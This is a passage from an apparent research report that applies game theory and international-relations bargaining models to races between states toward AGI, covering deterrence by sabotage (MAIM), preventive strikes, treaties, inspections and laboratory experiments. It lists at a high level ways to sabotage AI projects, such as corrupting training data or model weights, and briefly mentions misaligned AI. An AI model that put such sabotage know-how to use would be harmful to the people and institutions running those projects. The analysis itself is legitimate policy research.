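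All this assumes that another round follows. Suppose instead that each race has a probability h of settling the contest for good. Punishment then follows cheating only with probability 1 − h, and the effective weight on the next round falls to w(1 − h). A moderate revisionist with a w of 0.9 will cheat once h passes about 34 percent. If h is 1, its patience makes no difference. Repeated play can thus deter cheating among rivals who compete over successive models, where the next model may overtake the last, but it does not protect against a single decisive win.

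### A race that may end in any round

Abraham and colleagues build such an ending into a repeated version of their game. In every round, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. With probability u (p in their notation), AGI does not arrive in that round, and each country collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and plays on. Otherwise, AGI arrives and the game ends with the one-shot payoffs (A for first place and B for second, less c if either country accelerated).

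Let R₁ be a country's interim return when both stay on the baseline, R₂ its return when it alone accelerates, and R₃ its return when both accelerate. If each country must commit to one speed until AGI arrives, neither wants to abandon the baseline as long as

((1 − u)/u) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < R₁ − R₂,

where x is still the chance that a slow country beats a fast one. The left-hand side is the one-shot advantage of accelerating, multiplied by the odds that AGI arrives in this round. With x at 0.1 and c at 10, as before, that advantage is 2 for the moderate revisionist and 14 for the strong one. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, slow development must pay the moderate revisionist 0.22 more per round than cheating would, and the strong revisionist 1.56 more. The status-quo player would stay slow even if accelerating paid it up to 0.62 more.

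Countries that can react to each other do better. Under grim trigger, both stay on the baseline if

c + (u/(1 − u))(R₁ − R₃) > (1 − u)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + u(R₂ − R₃).

If all the interim returns are equal, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − u)(0.5 − x)(A − B), because a country that cheats gets better odds for only one round, and then both countries face the extra danger until AGI arrives. The moderate revisionist then cooperates unless the chance of AGI arriving in a single round exceeds 83 percent, and the strong revisionist cooperates unless it exceeds 42 percent.

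The strong revisionist can cooperate in this game, though no amount of patience would restrain it in the earlier one, because here AGI arrives even if both countries go slowly, as in the one-shot version. Each country has an even chance of winning whether both race or both go slowly, so a mutual race adds danger without improving either country's chances. The strong revisionist can therefore agree to slow down without giving up its aim of overturning the status quo.

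A country cannot punish cheating until it notices it, so a round lasts as long as cheating stays hidden. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month, the chance is 26 percent within six months and 46 percent within a year. With equal interim returns, a strong revisionist would therefore keep to the baseline if its rival could detect an accelerated programme within six months, but would cheat if it could hide one for a year.

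In the main grim-trigger result that Abraham and colleagues report, the interim returns accumulate over so many rounds as u approaches 1 that they outweigh everything else. Cooperation is then stable if those returns are higher when both countries go slowly than when both race. If racing brings higher returns, the same accumulation can undermine cooperation. Suppose a mutual race gives each country 1 more per round than mutual slowness, and AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round. Each country then gives up 19 by going slowly, which outweighs the danger it avoids, so even two status-quo players will race. When AGI is remote, commercial returns can therefore cause a race even if no country hopes to dominate the world.

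Abraham and colleagues keep u constant and list a changing probability as a possible extension. If AGI becomes more likely as knowledge accumulates, a revisionist that cooperates today may stop doing so near the end. A rival that foresees this would lose less future cooperation by cheating earlier. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both players cheat from the first.

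### When a lead becomes force

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains why cooperation can fail even without a definite last round. In Powell's model, states care only about their own gains, but a state that gains more than its partner in one period can use the difference to fight better in the next. If the harm from fighting is low enough for this advantage to matter, cooperation collapses. If the harm is so high that neither state would start a war, cooperation becomes possible again, although the states' wishes have not changed.

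On this account, a state that is not revisionist, and does not think its partner is, may still refuse a profitable deal because it sees that the partner could turn today's gains into force. In AI, a company or country that falls behind in ordinary products can try to catch up with its next model, but it might not get that chance if a rival's lead produced superior weapons.

James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) replaces the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a model in which states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A conquered state cannot retaliate in later rounds, so peace depends on each side having enough arms to make an attack unprofitable. The amount required depends on how much the other side wants to conquer. A state that doesn't know its rival's aims can arm against the greediest rival it might plausibly face, which wastes money if the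 rival turns out to be content, or it can arm less and accept some risk of war. It therefore has more options than racing or holding back. Even in a lasting peace, states pay for extra arms because a rival might be revisionist.

Fearon doubts that AI would bring a decisive victory over a nuclear power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would have to enable either a strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps working together in an operation that nobody could test in advance. The target country could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or move submarines into lakes. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices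 past it or send them by sea.

Fearon compares intense conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares such conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can hold out against a stronger one. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race will still be able to punish the winner.

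Fearon's argument gives a wolf, which wants to dominate everyone, more reason for restraint than it gives a jackal, which has limited aims. He accepts that a revisionist state with better AI-assisted targeting might seize territory in some circumstances, and gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. An auction may even favour such a state if the state cares more about the territory than the defender's allies do. Fearon acknowledges that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, although he thinks such powers fanciful, and that he takes no position on AI systems that act on their own account.

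Leaders may not share his confidence. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. Patell and Guest suggest that a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival's AI project if it expects that AI to threaten its survival.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

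If nobody could punish a winner after its victory, its rivals would have to stop it beforehand. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state bidding for sole control of superintelligence should expect other states to sabotage its project. Those states have reason to fear the bid whether or not the state keeps control of its AI, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would leave rivals at the state's mercy. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

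Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder:

- Spies read the messages of a rival's developers and learn what the project is doing.
- Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt training data, model weights or chips, so that the finished system disappoints.
- Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
- Missiles destroy data centres.
- States threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

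They think great powers are already in this situation, because sabotage is much easier than defence. Putting a giant data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

The standoff is supposed to make waiting safer, as it is for nuclear rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike as (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of acting, D is the size of the disaster, and π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If π is one half and I is negligible, the prize must be at least as large as the disaster. As π approaches zero, the required prize grows without limit. A credible threat of sabotage would also make waiting safer in an AI race, as long as it stopped every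 dangerous project.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that competition between states arises "not from a desire for dominance" but from the need to protect themselves. Deterrence by sabotage does not depend on this assumption. Let m be the probability that sabotage stops a project in time, and suppose that a state whose project is stopped receives a payoff of −10. Racing against a rival that holds back but stands ready to sabotage then has an expected payoff of (1 − m)T − 10m. At a 10 percent disaster risk, this deters the moderate revisionist if m is above 44 percent, and the strong revisionist if m is above 78 percent. The threat of sabotage can therefore deter a player that nothing else in the game would deter, including the threat of a mutual race. But being stopped must harm the racer beyond the loss of the project, because otherwise a revisionist would lose nothing by trying again.

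Deterrence also depends on the motives of the player making the threat, which must in effect promise that a rival that holds back will be safe. A status-quo player can promise this honestly because it has no wish to race against a restrained rival. A revisionist might go ahead itself after frightening the leader into stopping, and a leader that expected this would have little reason to stop. Two revisionists could still deter each other, but only if each could reliably sabotage the other.

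### Which laggard has more reason to strike

A state that launches a preventive attack strikes now to avoid a worse position later, and it can act out of either ambition or fear. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to their rivals. A state that is behind in the race could have either motive, and the two motives lead to different predictions about who attacks.

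Suppose a laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning if the race continues, and the disaster risk is 10 percent. A successful strike might restore the status quo by stopping both projects, for example because the victim retaliates in kind. It might instead stop only the leader, leaving the laggard free to race alone. The table shows what success would be worth before subtracting the cost of the attack.

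| Laggard | Value of continuing the race | Gain if both projects stop | Gain if only the leader's stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status-quo player (G = 1, L = 10) | −17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Frightened player (G = 1, L = 24.25) | −27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Moderate revisionist (G = 20, L = 10) | −13.6 | 13.6 | 21.6 |
| Strong revisionist (G = 50, L = 10) | −8.2 | 8.2 | 43.2 |

If an attack will end the race for everyone, the frightened player has the most reason to strike and the strong revisionist the least, because the revisionist would give up its chance of winning. If the attack removes only the leader, the strong revisionist has the most reason to strike, because it can then win unopposed. A smaller strike might slow the leader until the two were level. That would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent, which would be worth 0.27(G + L), so fear and ambition would again count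 equally.

Now suppose that a strike succeeds half the time and carries a 10 percent chance of a war that lowers the attacker's payoff by 100. The expected loss from war is 10, so a player attacks only if its expected gain from the strike is larger than that. If a successful strike would stop both projects, only the frightened player attacks. If it would stop only the leader's project, both revisionists attack too, the moderate one by a narrow margin. The status-quo player with an L of 10 attacks in neither case, so its threat to sabotage a reckless leader is not very credible. The same threat is more credible from a state that is terrified of losing.

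Deterrence therefore conflicts with reassurance. A leader that convinced its rivals it would treat them well after winning would lower their L and make them less likely to attack. But if the leader were secretly a revisionist, the same promise would weaken the threat of attack that kept it in check.

A laggard with no chance of winning gives up no victory of its own by launching a strike that would stop every project, so its ambition is irrelevant to the decision to strike. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay that argues for MAIM, predicts that Vladimir Putin will threaten sabotage if the United States nears superintelligence, although he has little chance of getting it first. A frightened Russia and an ambitious one would have the same reason to threaten sabotage if they expected an American victory to harm them equally. The frustrated laggards in Stafford and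 colleagues' model, by contrast, deploy a primitive AI of their own because they still hope to win.

Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is far behind. Drawing on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), Mueller observes that such a state might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". He points out that a leader might also attack to keep an advantage that a pursuer was about to erase. Yet being behind need not make a state desperate. Mueller thinks China might let American laboratories reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learned, and rely on putting it to use more effectively. A state with this plan would expect to lose little from coming second and would have good reason to leave the leader's laboratories running.

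### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely, and Burdette among those who think it least likely. Most objections to MAIM, however, concern whether threats of sabotage would work.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it. Even then, somebody might build a misaligned AI. A state that cannot see its rival's work may strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce these mistakes by using the threat of attack to win inspections. AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a facility was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.

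Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum welcome the fact that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. But they worry that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and any dispute over AI could then escalate to war. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, and compare this to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. A status-quo leader may have innocent reasons to protect its data centres, such as keeping out thieves, but its rivals could see the protection as preparation for a decisive win.

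Mueller expects that some covert operations would be too small to provoke retaliation, especially if the victim could not prove who was responsible. A revisionist could use such operations to hold back rivals while continuing its own project. But attacks large enough to cripple the whole American AI industry would be hard to disguise and might provoke a nuclear response.

The standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe works best if no country has to carry out its threat of sabotage. Root is more pessimistic. Root's one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country would sabotage its rival even if it were sure the rival would cooperate. Both countries therefore behave like revisionists, as this report uses the term, whatever their reasons.

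Root then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can make restraint stable when players use grim-trigger strategies. Powell's argument suggests how both results could be true of different technologies. Repetition helps if each round leaves the players about as strong as before, and hurts if an early lead makes a later attack easier. Root finds conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to stop the technology from spreading, but only after adding growing shared dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

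Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest note that Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of deterrence rules out trust between rivals without considering whether a state could deliberately build it. As explained earlier, restraint and assurance are most useful with a frightened rival. A formal treaty with a revisionist would need terms that both sides preferred to racing.

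Resilience depends less on the rival's motives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks, without trying to win the race or slow it. A country that could withstand a rival's victory would have a smaller L and so need less trust to hold back. It would also leave a revisionist less to gain from winning. If such defences cut the moderate revisionist's gain from 20 to below 11, it would no longer have a reason to race against a rival that held back.

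## Bargains and treaties with a rival that wants more

A revisionist that would race even against a rival it fully trusts may still hold back if someone offers it money, territory or a share of what AI produces in return. The deal can work as long as the revisionist prefers the offer to racing, even if it wants as much as before.

### The price of restraint

Suppose the disaster risk is 10 percent and a status-quo player offers to pay its rival to hold back. The payment is worth as much to the recipient as it costs the payer, and it does not change anyone's chances in a later race. The payer hands it over only after the recipient has held back. Money paid in advance would not affect a revisionist's choice, because the revisionist could keep it and race anyway.

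The offer needed to keep a revisionist from racing depends on what it could gain by cheating. A revisionist that cheats gets the payoff from racing alone if its rival discovers the race too late to join, but only the payoff from a mutual race if the rival notices at once and joins.

| Recipient | Price if the payer finds out too late | Price if the payer joins at once |
|---|---|---|
| Status-quo player that trusts the payer (G = 1) | 0 | 0 |
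| Moderate revisionist (G = 20) | 8 | 0 |
| Strong revisionist (G = 50) | 35 | 8 |

The payer expects a payoff of −14.05 from a mutual race, so it would pay up to about 14 to avoid one. That is enough to meet the moderate revisionist's price even without timely detection of cheating. The strong revisionist's price is 35 − 27d, where d is the chance that the payer notices cheating in time, so the payer can meet it only if d is at least 78 percent. The moderate revisionist needs no payment once d reaches 59 percent.

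Certain detection lowers the strong revisionist's price by 27 and the moderate one's by 8. It doesn't change the price for a status-quo player that trusts the payer, because that player doesn't want to race alone. Detection helps a frightened rival by letting it hold back without fear of a surprise.

Satisfying a rival's ambitions can cost more than the payer is willing to pay. With late discovery, this happens when G is above about 27. If the payer joins at once, it happens only when G is above about 63. A more frightened payer would pay more, up to 20.5 when L is 24.25, but this also makes it easier to exploit.

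The payer may not know which revisionist it faces. Suppose the payer could join any race at once, so that the moderate revisionist would hold back without payment and the strong one would demand 8. Offering 8 would satisfy both, but a rational payer offers nothing and risks a race unless the chance of facing the strong one is above 57 percent, because below that it is better off on average offering nothing. The revisionist cannot solve this problem by announcing its price, because a moderate one would also claim to be strong.

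### Whether a bargain exists

Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that states in a dispute should almost always have some agreement both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states are bargaining over 100 dollars. Either can start a war that costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 30. The cost of fighting creates this range of possible bargains, however much the two sides dislike each other.

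Fearon therefore rejected the common view that rational states can be in deadlock, a situation where no agreement could satisfy both. The strong revisionist is in deadlock in a narrower sense, because it prefers a mutual race to the unchanged status quo but would still accept the status quo plus 8.

Two strong revisionists cannot buy each other's restraint in this way, because each expects 8 from a mutual race and no payment between them can leave both with 8. War in Fearon's model only destroys value, whereas these two players expect the race to create more than it destroys. They could still agree to develop the technology slowly enough to remove the danger, rather than ban it. If each then had an even chance of finishing first, each would expect 20.

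The range of bargains can also disappear if both sides are too optimistic. Suppose the status-quo player and the strong revisionist each believe they have a 90 percent chance of winning a mutual race. The least the revisionist would accept rises to about 30, and the most the status-quo player would offer falls to about 10. Fearon thought that rational leaders could disagree about their odds only if each had private information, and that they often have reason to exaggerate their strength instead of revealing it. His result also requires leaders who do not enjoy gambling with their state's survival, and he named Hitler as a possible exception.

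Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to making a treaty before they discuss how to enforce it, and that each side's wish for the best terms conflicts with their shared interest in a deal. A revisionist may therefore keep racing during negotiations to improve its terms, even if it intends to settle.

### Prizes that no one can divide

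A decisive advantage in AI looks indivisible, since two rivals can't both dominate each other, but Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars. States can usually add money or other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They could also use lotteries, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. Fearon thought domestic politics was more likely to block such deals than the nature of the prize.

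Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war over an indivisible prize is in effect a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would do better with a lottery that had the same odds and destroyed nothing. But the loser might refuse to accept the result. Suppose two moderate revisionists toss a coin for the right to build the technology slowly and safely. Before the toss, each expects a payoff of 5, compared with −5.5 from a mutual race. After it, the loser is certain to lose 10 if it keeps its word, but could expect to gain up to 8 by racing against its slow rival. It will keep its word only if the winner or someone else can stop it from cheating.

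A similar problem affects any promise to share the prize later. In theory, the best deal between the strong revisionist and the status-quo player might be for the revisionist to build the technology safely, gain 50 and give the other player more than the 10 it loses. But a revisionist with a decisive advantage would have no reason to keep that promise.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

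Fearon attributed preventive war to the same inability to make binding promises. A rising state would like to promise moderation so that its declining rival does not attack while it still can, but the rival knows that the rising state can demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion. Before 1914, Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint.

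According to Powell, if the states care enough about the future, such bargains fail and the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − f) > f, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and f is the fraction of the disputed value that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, a bargain can survive a shift of up to 25 percentage points. If AI would raise the rising state's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, a bargain can survive only if war would destroy at least a third of the value.

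The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Fearon emphasised that the commitment problem does not depend on uncertainty about motives. But both states in his model always want a larger share of what they dispute, which makes them mild revisionists. A winner whose G was close to zero would have little reason to break its promise, but it would struggle to prove this beforehand, for the same reasons that other signals are hard to believe.

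A payment can also fail because it goes to the wrong people. In another of Powell's models, two factions share a state's wealth, and the one in power takes more. The ruling faction may start a war that both factions would do better to avoid if victory would help it stay in power. A laboratory head or ruling party might similarly reject a deal that would benefit their country. The deal would have to compensate the people who decide whether to accept it.

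Even a bargain that both sides can keep may cost too much over time. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. If the payer in the race game discounts the future at 5 percent a year, its limit of 14 is equivalent to paying about 0.7 a year forever. If a revisionist asked for more than that, the payer could prefer even a dangerous race.

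### Concessions that strengthen the recipient

All the prices so far assume that payments don't affect later races, but concessions between states often do. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. Fearon suggests that both sides wanted to avoid this war but that Stalin could not credibly promise to demand nothing more.

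Powell shows that a concession can strengthen its recipient without causing a war. If each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the weaker side can keep making small ones and never prefer to fight. The bargain fails when a single concession, such as control of a mountain pass, shifts power sharply. If war would destroy a fifth of the value in dispute, that shift has to be at least 25 percentage points for the bargain to fail. For AI, this suggests offering money or medicines before chips, and small numbers of chips before the weights of a leading model.

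The danger is much greater with a strong revisionist. Suppose the status-quo player can join any race immediately, but the chips it transfers improve the revisionist's chance of winning a later race. If that chance rises from 50 to 60 percent, the smallest transfer the revisionist will accept to keep holding back rises from 8 to about 13. The most the status-quo player will give rises only to about 15, because it still expects the same risk of disaster. Once the revisionist's chance of winning exceeds about 64 percent, no transfer is acceptable to both.

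The moderate revisionist never demands more than the other side would give. Even if it were certain to win, it would demand 8, and the other side would give up to 19 to avoid a hopeless race. For bargaining purposes, a rival's aims are limited if its demand stays within what others will give as the rival grows stronger. By contrast, a wolf with a G of 50 and no fear of defeat or disaster would demand 22.5 even at equal odds and with perfect detection.

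Powell gives the example of the 1930s, when Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to find out what would satisfy Hitler. Standard models in which ignorance causes war predict that they would have met his demands once they knew them. Instead, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more. Shortly before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Better information about a rival's aims therefore helps a negotiation only if the other side would rather meet those aims than fight.

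### Inspections that reveal too much

Most of these bargains depend on catching cheating in time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states rarely agree to the inspections that would make this possible. In the paper's model, one state can arm in secret and the other can reward it for not doing so. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much about the inspected state's defences that the other side would rather attack or arm against it (the security requirement).

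Let a be the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and τ the chance that inspectors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value that both sides save by having a deal, and N is what the new weapon would be worth to a cheat compared with being punished. If arming itself costs nothing, the transparency requirement is

(a + τ(1 − a))S ≥ aN.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10 percent and S is 10. Inspectors then need an 11 percent chance of catching an attempt in each period if the weapon is worth 20, and a 44 percent chance if it is worth 50.

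Coe and Vaynman write that with sufficient monitoring "it does not matter whether either side has revisionist interests". This is correct if inspections are harmless, since close enough monitoring can then deter any state from cheating. But revisionism matters when inspections expose secrets. A revisionist state has more to gain from cheating, so its rival must inspect it more closely. It also has more use for what it learns from its own inspections, so its rival can safely show it less. Either effect can leave no level of inspection that reveals enough to deter cheating but little enough to be safe for the state being inspected.

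Inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War faced two problems. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them when sanctions ended, so a brief inspection could not show that it had given them up for good. The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes, but the same office protected him from assassination, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's obstruction of inspections as evidence that he had weapons, but Coe and Vaynman argue that fear for his regime explains it better.

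Better-designed inspections can reduce the conflict between transparency and security. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty allowed much less access. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, although each side would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated the inspectorate.

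Treaty inspectors have to look inside a military project if it closely resembles a civilian one. If the technology is also part of many other military and commercial activities, inspections reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, which helped the naval treaties between the world wars work without inspections. Nuclear fuel plants can serve civilian or military purposes, but they are separate enough from the rest of a country's forces for inspections to be tolerable. Ordinary AI has both disadvantages, because its purpose is hard to see from outside and it is spreading through whole economies and armed forces.

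*The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would be an exception. Katzke and Futerman expect that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and not integrated with the rest of the economy, so inspectors could check for such a project without exposing much else. This is plausible for a dedicated government project in its own data centres, but less so if superintelligence emerges from the general-purpose models that companies already sell, trained on the same chips. A revisionist, which Katzke and Futerman's assumptions exclude, would also have more reason to disguise its project as a commercial one, or to wait until it could convert a commercial project quickly.

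States could avoid inspecting such technology by limiting how they use it instead of what they build, because rivals can observe an attack more easily than a capability. But such a limit works only if rivals can still respond after an attack, which a decisive advantage would prevent.

### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

A leader could also bargain with a laggard by offering it knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which two states make AI discoveries at random. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, and one of them, nobody knows which, will produce a transformative AI that benefits the winner and harms the loser. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the proposed deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either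 state breaks the deal, both return to racing.

The laggard saves the cost of research and receives designs that the leader has already tested, while the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. In one numerical example, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a lead of three or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If losing the race is made less harmful in the same example, the deal fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

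Under some conditions, sharing knowledge can prevent a race when cash payments cannot. If the leader pays the laggard to stop research, the gap widens until the laggard could never catch up, and then the leader stops paying. A laggard that expects this will race before it is too late. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take it and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that cheats. Fearon made a related point about the historical European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it.

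The deal can work despite some secrecy. In one extension, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, but the laggard may comply anyway if transformative AI is far away or accidents are likely or severe. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule.

The draft gives both states the same gain from winning and the same loss from defeat. It also assumes that the laggard will accept defeat, because the leader doesn't share the final discovery. A laggard more ambitious than the leader would probably need to be further behind before it agreed, and by then the leader might no longer be willing to share. The scheme therefore suits a revisionist with little chance of winning, or one that wants the economic benefits of AI more than dominance.

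Stafford and Trager compare this kind of bargain to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Yet some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, and joining was easiest for states that didn't want them. The treaty's success is therefore weak evidence that a similar deal would restrain a determined revisionist.

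### What proposed agreements would change

Sharing the benefits of AI can affect both ambition and fear. Suppose a reliable agreement required the winner to pay the loser 10. The moderate revisionist's gain from winning would fall to 10, and its loss from defeat would fall to zero. Racing alone would then be worth −1 instead of 8, so it would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same. The strong revisionist would still gain 26 by racing alone. The agreement would not change the value of a mutual race for either type of revisionist, because each would be as likely to receive the payment as to make it.

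Several proposals discussed earlier would work in other ways. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 resemble Coe and Vaynman's neutral monitor, and Patell and Guest's 2026 proposal to keep chips abroad would let the host punish cheating quickly. Others have called for a single international project to build superintelligence, which *The Manhattan Trap* lists among the more ambitious forms of cooperation.

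| Proposal | Fear of a rival's victory | Gain from winning | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner shares the proceeds | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| Leader shares older knowledge | Slightly lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| One international project | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| AI inspectors that report only violations | Lower | Unchanged | Higher |
| Chips kept abroad | Lower | Unchanged | Unchanged, but punishment is faster |

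The effects on fear and gain depend on enforcement. A winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to share the proceeds, and a member of the international project could take what it had learned and finish alone. Inspectors and hosted chips have the advantage of working before anyone has won. But a strong revisionist that expected a fast response would still demand 8, so inspections would have to come with a payment or a safe way to develop the technology that let the revisionist pursue some of its aims.

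## Laboratory experiments and war games

Experimenters can decide what each player wants, which nobody can do with a real government or company. They can pay one participant for overturning the status quo and another only for protecting it, then compare how the two behave.

### Whether peaceful players recognise each other

Kydd's reassurance model predicts that two trustworthy players can always find a first step that is risky enough to be convincing but not too risky to take. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested this with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. In each game, a computer paired two people at random and secretly made each one benign or hostile.

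| Outcome for a player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| It defects against a cooperator | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| It cooperates with a defector | $0 | $0 |

Both types of player lose 33 cents by cooperating with someone who defects, so they have equal reason to fear being exploited. The one difference is that only the hostile player earns more by exploiting a cooperative partner than by cooperating. The hostile player is therefore a revisionist in a prisoner's dilemma, and the benign one is a status-quo player with a trust threshold of 50 percent.

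Each pair played two rounds. The second round always used the amounts in the table, while the amounts in the first ranged from a fifth of those to double. Players knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. After the first round, they guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and then made their second-round choice.

Cooperation did work as a signal. When the first round was played for a fifth of the full stakes, benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals, not much more than their share of all players. When it was played for double the full stakes, they sent nearly 85 percent. Hostile players became much less willing to cooperate as soon as the stakes rose above the lowest level, even where the model predicts they would keep up the disguise.

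But pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate. Under the model, they should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their cooperation rate peaked at a little over 40 percent, when the first round was played for 60 percent of the full stakes. When each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign, the highest rate was 54 percent. When the chance was one-third, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes, although Kydd had argued that such pairs could cooperate however mistrustful they were at first.

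Many benign players were too suspicious for their own good. Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which a benign player would have earned more by cooperating in the first round, given how other participants behaved, and found that 43 percent of benign players in those conditions defected anyway. In one such condition, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and defecting earned 65. Defectors also learned less from a partner's cooperation. They raised their estimate of the probability that the partner was benign by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for cooperators, and guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for cooperators. Players' behaviour hardly changed with practice over sessions of 24 to 43 games.

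Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of what rational states must do, but may describe how some people behave. Only some players seem disposed to assume the worst, which makes conduct even weaker evidence of motive than the models suggest. Even under the best conditions in the experiment, about half the pairs in which neither player wanted to exploit the other ended in conflict. An observer who saw only their last moves could easily have mistaken one of the players for a revisionist.

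### Temptation and fear varied separately

Economists divide the incentive to defect in a prisoner's dilemma into greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and fear, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. In the two-player race game at a 10 percent disaster risk, the moderate revisionist and the frightened player with an L of 24.25 have similar fear, but only the revisionist has any greed. In the laboratory, experimenters can change either greed or fear while holding the other fixed.

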